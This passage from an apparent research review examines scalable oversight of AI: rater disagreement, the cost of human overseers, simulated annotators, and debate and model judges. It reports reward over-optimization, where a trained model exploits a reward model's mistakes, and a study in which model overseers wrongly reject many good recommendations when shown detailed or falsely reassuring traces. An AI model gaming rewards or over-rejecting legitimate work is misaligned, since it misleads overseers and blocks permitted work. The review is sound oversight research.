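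| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes by raters. On these figures, however, much of it concerns taste, and only a small part concerns anything like moral values. The method also has a weakness, because the researchers inferred causes from the text of the answers and did not ask the raters. Two answers nearly always differ in length or layout, so a careless vote could look like a preference about style.

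Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous votes cannot reveal why raters disagree. When raters split evenly between two answers, they may all be wavering, half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or all may consider the answers equally good and pick one only because the form requires it. All three situations produce the same votes, but the first calls for averaging out the noise, the second for serving the two groups separately, and the third for asking a better question.

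Two changes to the form would separate lasting disagreement from wavering and indifference. The first is to ask some people the same question twice, because disagreement is lasting only to the extent that people disagree with each other more often than with their own earlier answers. If people split into two firm camps of equal size, two people picked at random disagree 50% of the time, but nobody changes their own answer. The second is to let people answer "neither" or "both", which separates wavering from indifference.

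Saravanan and colleagues tested the approach only on simulated data, in which each question had 512 ordinary votes and up to 64 repeated ones. Even lasting disagreement may not be about values, because a rater who misunderstands a question may misunderstand it the same way every time. The three-day retest described earlier measured only whether participants agreed with their own earlier judgments, since each one judged answers to their own chat history.

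Other recent work looks for structure in the disagreement. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) groups raters by their inferred values and measures how much disagreement remains within each group. On DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, grouping explained more of the disagreement as the researchers added richer social and cultural descriptions. Part of that gain may be automatic, because smaller groups have fewer members who can disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) describes the disagreement among its expert raters as "framework-based and normative", meaning they judged safety by different standards, so hiring experts would not remove that sort of disagreement.

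A transit decision is more like the mental-health case than a request for a short answer about jewellery. Values therefore probably cause a larger share of disagreement in the work amplification is meant for than in ordinary chat data, but these studies give no figure for that share.

Scripted and simulated overseers may hide disagreement about values. Zhang and colleagues had a language-model judge compare pairs of answers that people had also compared, and allowed it to declare a tie. On MultiPref, it named a winner in 74% of the pairs that divided people and 73% of those on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%. On 21 prompts from another benchmark where the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, the automatic scoring always favoured the answer that complied.

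### Whose values should the tree follow?

The simplest policy is to follow one person's values throughout. This is the closest a real project can come to HCH, and it is reasonable when X works for one client or an accountable official. Other staff can still do most of the work if they answer as they think that person would. They are then predicting the person's answers, which the person can check, rather than disputing values. List and Pettit describe a milder version where the chosen person decides only when the group's judgments conflict, and others can appeal.

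If one person makes all the decisions, everyone else loses their say, which is hard to defend for a public transit system. That person's blind spots would also affect every branch, and asking the same person again would not expose them. One person would also struggle to supply enough decisions, since Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more than the thousands their script provided.

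Written rules can let people with different values work in the same tree. A city council might define a design as affordable if it costs less than 2% of the annual budget, and as fair if no district loses more than a tenth of its service. Overseers could apply these definitions without sharing the values behind them, and residents could see the rules and campaign to change them. Rules can also specify in advance which questions the overseers vote on, so that the final answer always follows from their earlier answers.

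However, the council must first agree on the rules, and people differ about which questions should come first. One overseer may start from a definition of fairness and accept whatever design follows, while another may be certain that the design is unacceptable and conclude that the definition must be wrong. A tree that follows the rules strictly can approve a design that most or even all of its overseers would reject. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. A majority accepts each of the three premises in favour of doing so, yet all three vote against it. Rules also cover only the cases their writers foresaw, so overseers must rely on their own values for the rest.

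Using a separate model for each group would preserve more of the original disagreement. Each group would have its own overseers, its own H′ and its own X, so nobody would have to average incompatible values, and each tree would be closer to one made up of copies of a single person. The approach suits tasks where the groups don't need to agree on one answer, such as personal advice.

Training a separate model for each group suits a transit system much less well, because the city can build only one. The models would produce several recommendations, and somebody would still have to choose. Each group also needs enough overseers to supply its own training data, and its members will not agree on everything. Identifying the groups is also difficult. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between annotators, separates differences between groups from differences between individuals,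 and a model for each group captures only the first. Chua and colleagues mention methods that train one model with several groups in view, such as MaxMin-RLHF, but even these require a decision about how much each group counts.

The remaining option is to report the disagreement. A subanswer might be that design A is better if the city values speed above access, and B is better otherwise. The overseers in the tree would then work out the facts and leave the choice of values to whoever asked the question. This is honest, and it gives the user information that a single score would hide.

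Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. A wide range signals a possible conflict between the criteria raters used. They tested the model on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, without labels showing which criterion each rater had used. One version attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden context when trained on the mixed data, compared with 11% and 23% when trained on each criterion separately.

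Zhang and colleagues found it harder to identify individual disputes. They measured how often a model rates a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than an undisputed one, so guessing would score 50%. Standard reward models scored slightly below 50%, and the best models that predict a range of scores reached 62% on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2. A tree that relied on even the best of these models would miss many conflicts.

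Reports also become unwieldy as they pass up the tree. Five independent value questions with two possible answers each give 32 combinations, and the best design may depend on the combination. Reporting only percentages would be shorter but lose essential information. In the three-overseer case, two-thirds consider the design affordable and two-thirds consider it fair, but those figures are the same whether one or two of the three consider it both. To preserve that difference, reports must keep each overseer's answers together up to the root, where someone still has to decide what to build.

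## What do human overseers cost in time and money?

Voting, planted errors and separate records of each overseer's answers all require more human work. The fifth reliability condition is that a project can afford this work. The scripted experiments of 2018 did not estimate the cost of human time. Later experiments used human overseers, and some recorded how long the work took.

### From calls to working hours

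Suppose that a person spends two minutes on each call that the 2018 experiments made to the script, an optimistic assumption for a question about transit policy. The call counts that Christiano and colleagues give for each task then convert as follows.

| Task | Calls to the script | Hours for one person | Hours with votes of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of assignments | 6,000 | 200 | 600 |
| Permutation powering | 7,000 | 233 | 700 |
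| Sum over a wildcard pattern | 10,000 | 333 | 1,000 |
| Cluster labels | 20,000 | 667 | 2,000 |
| Shortest path | 24,000 | 800 | 2,400 |

The shortest-path task would take one person 20 weeks of full-time work. At an assumed $30 an hour, that would cost $24,000, or $72,000 if three people voted on each answer. Supplying even ten million of the correct answers that supervised learning needed would take people about 333,000 hours at the same speed.

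The paper doesn't define a call precisely, so it could mean a single decision, such as asking one subquestion, or the handling of a whole question. Handling one question took between 3 and 10 calls to the human predictor H′. If each call to the script covered a whole question, the 800 hours would become roughly 2,400 to 8,000.

### Branching and depth

Nobody assembles the whole tree during training, so the cost of training depends on how many decisions H′ needs to learn from, not on the size of the tree. But to test whether a tree of people gives good answers, researchers need people to fill every node, and the cost of that rises steeply as the tree grows.

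In a tree of N nodes, somebody has to write an answer at every node and a question for every node except the top one. That makes 2N − 1 decisions. (The error calculations earlier counted only one judgment per node.) At two minutes per decision, the totals are:

| Subquestions per overseer | Levels below the top | Nodes | Decisions | Hours | Hours with votes of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 127 | 253 | 8 | 25 |
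| 5 | 4 | 781 | 1,561 | 52 | 156 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,906 | 7,811 | 260 | 781 |
| 10 | 4 | 11,111 | 22,221 | 741 | 2,222 |

Voting triples the cost, while one more level multiplies it by about five in a tree with five subquestions per overseer.

*Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, describes a more extreme case. Ought studied whether people could solve hard problems by each contributing a small part without knowing the overall task. In the paper's thought experiment, a person has 15 minutes to answer a question and 100 equally able assistants, who each have 15 minutes and, in a further step, 100 assistants of their own. These imaginary assistants answer instantly, but real ones would need about 25 hours of work for the first layer, 2,500 hours for the second, and 250,000 hours for a third.

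### People in the nodes, 2018 to 2020

In late 2018, Ought also tried the idea with real people in seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI and similar organisations. Most sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. A participant saw one node at a time and usually had 90 seconds to answer it or split it further.

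A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took Ought's groups at least one to two hours, roughly twelve times as long. They finished only a few of the questions they attempted, though Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

The 90-second limit also made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how many characters a participant could read and write. Filling a complete tree took too long, so Ought added participants who had full background information and no time limit. They directly answered the subquestions from which the researchers expected to learn least.

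In a second format, called Relay, programmers worked one after another on mathematical programming puzzles. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then handed over to someone who had not seen the earlier work. At Ought's interim count, 98 players had spent about 47 hours on 281 attempts at 40 problems and had solved four of them.

One person working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so 47 hours might have been enough for 30 problems or more. This comparison is loose because Ought did not give the same problems to people working alone, some players could not have solved them under any conditions, and fifteen of the problems received at most 40 minutes of work.

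However, handovers clearly took up time and spread mistakes. A player who inherited long notes could spend most of the ten minutes reading them, and a one-line bug survived to the end of the longest chain, which had 41 players. Players did better when they used part of their turn to prepare for the next player, for example by restating the problem or writing a test for a piece of code, but most needed several attempts to learn this. Overseers in a tree would need similar training before their decisions were worth recording.

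By January 2020 Ought had moved from answering questions to checking arguments. Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell true claims from false ones. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then argued for the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations that undermined each step. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence for it. A claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

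The main analysis covered 49 claims with about four steps each, and on average seven or eight people judged each step. The method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Judges who saw the claim without any evidence did no better than chance. But Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, and two other rules it tried were right 59% and 55% of the time.

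The method used about 32 judgments per claim. At two minutes each, that is just over an hour, without counting the experts' work on the arguments. Anyone could have read the review in a few minutes. The comparison would be different for material that no one person could read, which is what amplification is meant for, but the overhead is large. A simpler version, in which judges saw quotations for the main claim and no subclaims, was right 65% of the time with only seven judgments per claim. Ought could not show that the longer arguments did better.

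More votes would not have prevented most of the mistakes. Nine false claims passed under one of the rules. In eight, judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing, and in eight, some steps were too complex to judge easily. Because the pool of participants was small, many of them also judged several steps of the same argument and so knew more than the design intended. Ought asked participants whether this had affected them and excluded their judgments if it had. Avoiding it altogether would have required more people, so independent judgments cost more than the same number from a few regular staff.

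### Summarising books at OpenAI, 2021

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, applied a simplified form of amplification to whole novels. A fixed program divided each book into about 200 passages. The language model GPT-3 summarised each passage, then combined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. People wrote sample summaries for individual summarising tasks and chose the better of two summaries from the model, and OpenAI trained the model on both the samples and the choices.

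The models are old now, but people don't read any faster than they did in 2021, so the measured times are still useful.

| Work | Average time |
|---|---|
| Reading one passage | 2.5 minutes |
| Writing a summary of it | 4 minutes more |
| Comparing two summaries of it | 1.5 minutes more |
| Reading a whole book | over 12 hours |
| Writing a summary of the book | over 1 hour more |

Summarising a whole book directly took over 50 times as long as one task in the decomposition tree. In the time people need for 100,000 of these smaller tasks, they could summarise at most 2,000 whole books. This is good evidence that decomposition can greatly reduce the time overseers spend per label.

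The saving depends on a model writing the other summaries in the tree. People would have needed roughly 26 hours to write every summary for one book, at 6.5 minutes per passage and about 12 minutes for each of the 20 summaries above the passages. One person could read and summarise the book in half that time. Wu and colleagues considered building the trees with people "prohibitively expensive".

The times in the table also leave out much of the work that makes labels reliable. Labellers trained extensively, and a second labeller often gave detailed feedback on finished work, to which the first could reply. For the final test, two labellers read and summarised each of 40 books, which took over 1,000 hours in total, before anyone rated the model's summaries. The two then agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the model's summaries were better.

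To keep the tasks short, labellers checked each summary only against the text directly beneath it in the tree, not the whole book. This saved time but hid some errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model reported a marriage proposal because the passage alone was unclear. A labeller higher in the tree sees only the summary and has no reason to doubt it. The whole-book summaries received lower ratings than any of the individual tasks, as one would expect if errors accumulate on the way up. A large tree depends on overseers to catch bad subanswers, and those who never look at the source will catch fewer of them.

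Training on the upper levels was disappointing too. One model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the summary that combined them. It did about as well on whole books as models trained on entire trees, and the last of the full-tree models was noticeably worse than its predecessor. Wu and colleagues found no clear explanation and could not rule out a bug. One possible cause they list is that labellers agreed with each other less when the summaries they had to combine were incoherent. A project that has people work on the top of the tree before the lower levels work well will therefore pay the same price for noisier labels.

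### Recursive critique in 2025

A more recent experiment tested whether extra human effort is more useful for reviewing answers than for collecting more of them. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, recruited 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time as annotators, and gave them 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. Two people answered each question and explained their reasoning. Two critics each read both answers and gave a verdict. A reviewer then read the answers and critiques and gave a final verdict.

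That chain uses five people's work, so Wen and colleagues compared it with a majority vote on five separate answers.

| Subject | One answer | Vote of five | Review of two critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49% | 56% | 61% |
| School mathematics | 66% | 82% | 91% |
| Chinese reading | 72% | 80% | 84% |
| Figure puzzles | 65% | 78% | 80% |
| Civil service exam | 70% | 84% | 86% |

Review did better in every subject, though the difference on the figure puzzles was a single question. In two subjects the researchers added another layer of review and compared it with a vote of seven. In mathematics, review was 94% accurate and the vote 86%. In English, review was 67% accurate and the vote 57%.

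A single judgment took between 10 and 18 minutes on average, far more than the two minutes assumed above. In mathematics, a reviewed answer took about 74 minutes of human work, and five separate answers together took about 73. The reviewers also saw everything written before their turn, whereas an overseer in an amplification tree sees only one question and its subanswers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to use extra judgments at one node than about whether a tree works.

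Human time fell sharply when a language model wrote the answers and the earlier critiques, because a person then had only one judgment to make, which took about 15 to 25 minutes. On difficult mathematics questions with the larger of two models, people scored 44% alone, 69% after reading the model's answers, 70% after also reading its critiques, and 66% after reading one more layer of critiques. The model itself scored between 62% and 64%. The last layer lowered people's accuracy in three of the four combinations of subject and model, so adding layers of AI critique does not guarantee better human judgments, even though it adds little human time.

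### Why slowness is a separate problem

Hiring more people does not always bring answers sooner. The 781-node tree needs 52 hours of work at two minutes per decision. If overseers can send out all their subquestions without waiting for replies, and hundreds of colleagues are ready to answer, the tree could finish in about 50 minutes. But amplification also allows each subquestion to depend on the previous answer, in which case the work takes 52 hours however many people the project employs.

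Christiano and colleagues write that AI assistants have an advantage over human teams because the assistants can work in sequence, and many tasks are hard to divide among people working at the same time. This helps only if each step is fast.

Delay does more damage during training, because X keeps changing while people work. A sensible overseer ignores X's incoherent early subanswers but relies on the better ones that come later. Suppose each decision takes two days to reach H′ because a second person has to review it, and X improves a great deal in that time. H′ will then have many examples of overseers ignoring bad subanswers but few of overseers using good ones. Doubling the staff would double the examples but wouldn't make them more recent.

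A developer can avoid this by pausing training until new labels arrive, but its computers then sit idle and the project takes longer. In each round, Wu and colleagues collected comparisons of summaries from their current best model, trained a reward model to predict people's choices, and used it to train the summariser for up to 200,000 practice tasks. After each round, the model still had to work with unfamiliar material, especially high in the tree, because the summaries it had to combine now came from a changed model.

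Leaving longer gaps between rounds is also risky. Wen and colleagues observe that developers rely on fixed reward models because collecting human feedback in real time is difficult, and that a model in training can learn to exploit these reward models' mistakes. New human labels correct this only for a while.

The script of 2018 had no delay at all, so its results leave open how much delay the process can tolerate.

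### Dividing a fixed budget

A project with a fixed number of hours has to choose between asking more questions, collecting more votes on each question, and allowing more time for each judgment. If n is the number of questions, v the number of votes on each, and t the minutes per judgment, the total is n × v × t. Here are four ways to spend 800 hours:

| Questions | Votes on each | Minutes per judgment |
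|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 8,000 | 3 | 2 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 6 |
| 2,667 | 3 | 6 |

The choice between voting and extra time depends on why people make mistakes. Suppose that two-minute judgments are wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, a vote of three reduces this to 2.8%, so a single six-minute judgment is better only if its error rate is below that. Now suppose that half of the errors come from a group of questions, 5% of the total, that nearly everyone gets wrong. Voting then leaves an error rate of almost 6%, which a six-minute judgment could more easily beat. But extra time doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the confirmation-bias experiments described earlier, people who spent 20 minutes researching each question online still did no better than the model they were checking.

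Collecting several votes on each comparison takes more time than it might seem, because every voter has to read the material. In the book project, one person needs four minutes to read a passage and compare two summaries of it, so panels of three could judge 4,000 pairs in 800 hours. A single labeller can compare three pairs for the same passage in seven minutes, so the same 800 hours would yield about 20,600 comparisons with one vote each. Wu and colleagues took the second approach and accepted that one person's labels for the same passage would be more closely correlated.

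It is probably better to train H′ on many questions with one vote each, because H′ already averages out much of the random error and needs a wide variety of cases. Extra votes and longer judgments are more valuable for test questions, where researchers need to know whether a particular answer is right.

The time needed also depends on the kind of judgment overseers make. In an experiment on single passages, Wu and colleagues found that 5,000 written summaries plus 5,000 comparisons trained a model about as well as 10,000 written summaries. At the speeds they measured, the mixed set takes about 690 hours to produce and the all-written set about 1,080. Overseers in amplification could also save time by choosing between proposed subquestions instead of writing their own, but X or another model would then have to propose good ones.

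### How much the human predictor saves

H′ saves far more time and money than any of these choices, and the 2018 paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Each training run used 100,000 to 200,000 batches of 50 contexts, with 8 to 128 questions per context, and reused each answered question about ten times. That implies between 4 million and 128 million answered questions per run. Even at the lowest figure, with only one two-minute decision per question, a person would need about 133,000 hours to do what H′ did. The largest number of calls to the script converts to 800 hours, so H′ removed more than 99% of the work the overseer would otherwise have done.

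Christiano and colleagues expect H′ to save work on realistic tasks too, but how much is uncertain. The 2018 script followed a few simple rules, so H′ only had to learn those. People asking about transit systems or medical research don't follow such rules, so H′ would probably need many more decisions from them.

Suppose H′ needs 2.4 million decisions, 100 times as many as in the shortest-path task. At two minutes each, these would take 80,000 hours, a year's work for forty people. The cost would be $2.4 million at $30 an hour, or $12 million for specialists at $150. A large AI company could afford this, but most university groups could not, which helps explain why researchers turn to prompted models. Judgments as slow as those in Wen and colleagues' experiment would multiply the cost by five or more.

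H′ does not speed up the human decisions it still needs, so late labels are still a problem for it. It also learns any errors its overseers share, which a later section covers.

The project must also keep checking H′ against people. Suppose it tests each new version on 2,000 fresh questions, with three people judging each one for two minutes. Each test takes 200 hours of judging, so if the project updates H′ every week, it needs five people working full-time on the tests alone.

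## Do results change when simulated overseers are given human weaknesses?

Few research groups could pay five people to test H′ every week, so it would help if cheap simulated overseers made the kinds of mistakes people make. Some researchers have programmed mistakes into a simulated rater, and others have given a language model beliefs or a personality. These experiments were on preference labelling and debate, not amplification, but they show how much a result can depend on how a simulated person errs.

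### Programmed weaknesses, 2021

In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated teachers for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a high reward. The agent controlled a simulated robot in four tasks, such as walking on four legs or pressing a button. The teacher compared pairs of short clips of the robot's behaviour, and the agent learned a reward function from the teacher's choices. Each task also had a true reward, which let the researchers measure how well the agent did.

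An ideal teacher always picks the clip with the higher total reward. Lee and colleagues changed one feature of this teacher at a time:

| Teacher | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | Usually picks the better clip, but less reliably when the two are close |
| Mistaken | Picks the worse clip 10% of the time, at random |
| Short-sighted | Gives each moment 0.9 times the weight of the next, so the end of a clip counts most |
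| Skipping | Declines to choose when both clips earn less than a set reward |
| Undecided | Calls two clips equal when their rewards are close |

The stochastic teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model. If one clip's total reward is higher by Δ, the teacher picks it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where β measures how rational the teacher is. With β = 1, the value in the tests, the teacher picks the better clip 95% of the time when Δ is 3 but only 62% of the time when Δ is 0.5. People behave somewhat like this, since participants in the three-day retest described earlier were least consistent on close comparisons. The mistaken teacher errs equally often on easy and hard pairs. The short-sighted teacher is not random at all. It gives a moment ten steps before the end about a third of the weight of the last one, and it would make the same mistake every time it saw the same pair.

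Lee and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is an updated version of a 2017 method for learning from human preferences. PEBBLE is a newer method that rescores all the agent's past experience whenever the reward function changes. PEBBLE did better in most of the tasks, but both often performed poorly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. Label smoothing, a standard technique that makes a model less confident in its training labels, did not solve the problem.

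On hard tasks such as four-legged walking, the skipping and undecided teachers produced better agents than the ideal teacher did. This suggests that declining to choose provides useful information, which is another reason to let overseers answer "neither" or "both".

The mistaken teacher was also more reliable than people seem to be. A teacher that errs at random 10% of the time would repeat its own choice on 82% of pairs, while people did so on 68% in the three-day retest. Its errors still harmed training, whereas swapping 10% of labels in Wu's experiments barely changed a reward model's accuracy. The difference may arise because training an agent on a learned reward steers it toward cases where the reward is wrong, so a small loss of accuracy can do more damage than it would on a fixed test.

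Each agent learned from a single simulated teacher that did not change during training. *B-Pref* therefore covers random error and one kind of systematic error, but not tiredness, drifting criteria or disagreement among overseers. Lee and colleagues note that weaknesses simulated separately may not match real behaviour, and that researchers could combine them in more complex teachers.

### AlpacaFarm and over-optimization, 2023

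When a system trains against a learned reward model, its score can keep rising while its answers get worse, because it has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Researchers call this over-optimization.

*AlpacaFarm*, a paper from Stanford University, tested whether simulated annotators would reproduce this effect. It used 13 annotators built from three OpenAI models: five from GPT-4, four from ChatGPT and four from the older Davinci003. The annotators differed in their instructions, the examples they received and how many pairs they judged at once. One GPT-4 annotator was explicitly instructed to prefer long answers, and another to prefer short ones.

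To imitate how people contradict their own earlier judgments, the researchers then replaced half of the training labels with coin tosses. A coin toss is wrong half the time, so this reversed 25% of the labels. It also cut the cost of a thousand comparisons by the 13 simulated annotators from about $12 to $6, because a coin toss needs no call to a model. Crowdworkers cost about $300 for the same number.

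Without the noise, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth crowdworker and 68% for the best single GPT-4 prompt. By the usual standard of agreement, that one prompt was at least as good a substitute for crowdworkers as the whole pool of simulated annotators.

In training, a single GPT-4 prompt was a worse substitute for people than the noisy pool was. The researchers trained models on labels from each of the three sources and had the same kind of judge evaluate the results. With people and with the noisy pool, answers improved up to a point and then got worse as training optimized the reward further. With the single prompt, they kept improving, which would have led researchers to conclude that they could train for much longer than was safe. The single prompt also made a simple method, generating 1,024 answers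 and keeping the one with the highest reward, look much better than reinforcement learning. When people provided the labels and judged the results, reinforcement learning had a win rate of 55% against a reference model, compared with 51% for the simple method.

A further experiment separated the effect of noise from the effect of annotator variety. Variance in the table is the share of labels that differ from the majority of three other labels from the same source.

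| Source of labels | Variance | Did over-optimization appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 annotators with noise | 0.43 | Yes, most strongly of the simulated sources |
| One GPT-4 prompt with noise | Not given | Apparently |
| 13 annotators without noise | 0.26 | No |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |

Noise mattered much more than variety. This may be partly because the annotators were less varied than you would expect from a group of 13, since their verdicts clustered by underlying model.

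The researchers tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate at which over-optimization appeared. They did not base it on how often crowdworkers contradict themselves. The experiment shows that enough random noise can produce over-optimization, but it is still only a hypothesis that noise causes it in human data.

The test also could not detect errors that training and evaluation shared. Crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and simulated annotators did so 64% of the time. Picking the highest-reward answer out of 16 roughly doubled the average answer length, from 278 to 570 characters. If the extra length was padding, the judges would probably have rewarded it in the evaluation too, raising the win rate. Over-optimization in this experiment means drifting from what the same judges usually prefer, even if those preferences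 are mistaken.

Despite these limits, the simulation was a good guide to which methods work best. Its ranking of eleven models had a correlation of 0.98 with their ranking when people supplied the labels and judged the results, or 0.94 counting only the models the researchers had trained themselves. The detailed settings transferred less well. For example, the best reinforcement learning penalty for moving too far from the starting model was ten times larger for human labels than for simulated ones.

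Realistic noise also made the simulated labels worse for training a model meant for use. In human evaluations, the starting model had a win rate of 44%. After reinforcement learning on the noisy pool's labels, the win rate was 43%, compared with 50% after training on labels from the single consistent prompt. A project may therefore need noisy simulated labelers to predict the results of training on human labels, and a consistent one to train the best model it can without them.

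These results matter for amplification mainly when X maximises a learned reward function instead of imitating the overseer's answers. If such an experiment uses a perfectly consistent overseer, it could badly overestimate how long X can safely train.

### People and models judging the same debates

More recent work tries to simulate what people believe as well as how often they make mistakes. Debate is a convenient setting for this because people and models can judge the same arguments.

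In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues ran debates about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges were right 60% of the time without a debate and 88% with one, while model judges went from 48% to 76%. Both gained 28 percentage points, so the model judges gave a good estimate of how much debate helped humans, even though they were less accurate both with and without it.

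Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19, which people tend to have stronger opinions about than stories. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views of the disease and half with sceptical ones. For each claim, the judges gave a first answer, questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued for opposite sides, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 70%. When a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side, accuracy fell from 61% to 60%.

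Rahman and colleagues then replaced the human judges with models and gave some of the models a persona that matched a participant's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |

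The researchers regard the persona judges as promising supervisors because these judges were the most accurate. They were less successful at simulating people. After debates, they gave the same verdict as the person they imitated 66% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o without a persona (68%). For sceptical participants, adding the persona lowered agreement from 70% to 65%.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time will agree on about 61% of true-or-false claims if their mistakes are unrelated. By this rough calculation, the persona judges' mistakes had little connection with those of the people they were supposed to resemble. The judges without personas did better, agreeing 68% of the time when about 58% would be expected by chance. In the sessions with a single adviser, however, personas raised agreement from 52% to 65%.

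In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of judges on claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. The human experiments had 507 participants, about half of whom began with a false general belief about their topic. For example, a participant might believe that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, then read a debate about American policy toward them. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The model judges either answered with no assigned belief or were told to hold a true or false one.

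| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, no assigned belief | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no assigned belief | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2, assigned beliefs | 52% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, assigned beliefs | 52% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned beliefs | 50% | 60% |

Debate clearly helped people, but its effect on models depended on which model was judging. The drop in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy without an assigned belief was not statistically significant. Neither kind of model judge is a fair comparison with people. Judges without an assigned belief could already answer most questions correctly, so debate could add little, while assigned beliefs were harder to change than people's own beliefs. When Claude Sonnet 4 was assigned a false belief, it was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after. It may have treated the belief as an instruction,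 whereas a person who learns that supersonic airliners flew for decades can change their mind.

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges. After a debate, a majority vote of human judges was right 62.5% of the time, and weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 65%. Individual judges in the same data were right 61% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. Increasing a panel of model judges from three to seven made no significant difference. This is partly because the researchers assigned beliefs so that one side always had a majority of exactly one judge, and in half of the panels the majority held the false belief. If the judges stick to their assigned beliefs, a vote of seven will be wrong about as often as a vote of three.

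The mix of models mattered more than the size of the panel. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed their verdicts after a debate, accuracy went from 51% to 48%, which could have been chance. When the panel used five models with different personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. In the single-model panels, judges in the minority often gave way to the majority, and those with the right answer did so more often than those with the wrong one. An experiment that uses the same model for every judge may therefore underestimate what a panel can do.

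Studies with only model judges cannot show differences like these. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) lists among its limitations that a model judge may not replicate human judgment on subjective questions where the judge's earlier beliefs matter. The experiments with both human and model judges support that caution and show that writing the beliefs into a prompt does not remove the problem.

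### Faults that come with the model

Replacing a person with a model also adds the model's own faults. The simulated annotators in *AlpacaFarm* tended to prefer whichever answer came first and answers written by the same model as themselves. The researchers could correct for the first bias by randomising the order. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found a broader version of the second, in which model judges favour models similar to themselves. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Using judges from several AI companies may therefore provide less independence than it seems to.

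The way an assistant presents its work can also change a model's verdict. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave five model overseers 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements. The recommendation either met them all or broke exactly one, and the displayed customer reviews always included the review that exposed any mistake. The study varied the trace, a written account of the steps the assistant claimed to have taken, from no account to a detailed one that falsely claimed to have checked the broken requirement.

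The overseers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail, so the false assurances did not fool them. But as the trace grew more detailed, they also rejected more good recommendations:

| Overseer | Good recommendations rejected, no trace | Good recommendations rejected, most detailed trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% |
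| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 | 22% and 26% | 30% and 37% |
| All five together | 39% | 60% |

Chen and colleagues explain this with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between an overseer's ability to tell good work from bad and how much doubt it needs before rejecting something. A detailed trace barely changed that ability but made the overseers more willing to reject. In about 60% of the mistaken rejections, the overseer explained that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling each review with its restaurant eliminated that complaint and reduced the rejections, but in the three most affected models they still rose with the length of the trace. The overseers' confidence was little help in spotting mistaken rejections. Qwen3-Next-80B averaged 94% confidence when it wrongly rejected good work and 95% when it rightly accepted it.

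In a tree of judgments, such an overseer would create a lot of unnecessary work. If 10 of 1,000 subanswers were wrong, and the overseer rejected all 10 along with 60% of the good ones, it would send back 604 subanswers, 594 of them good.

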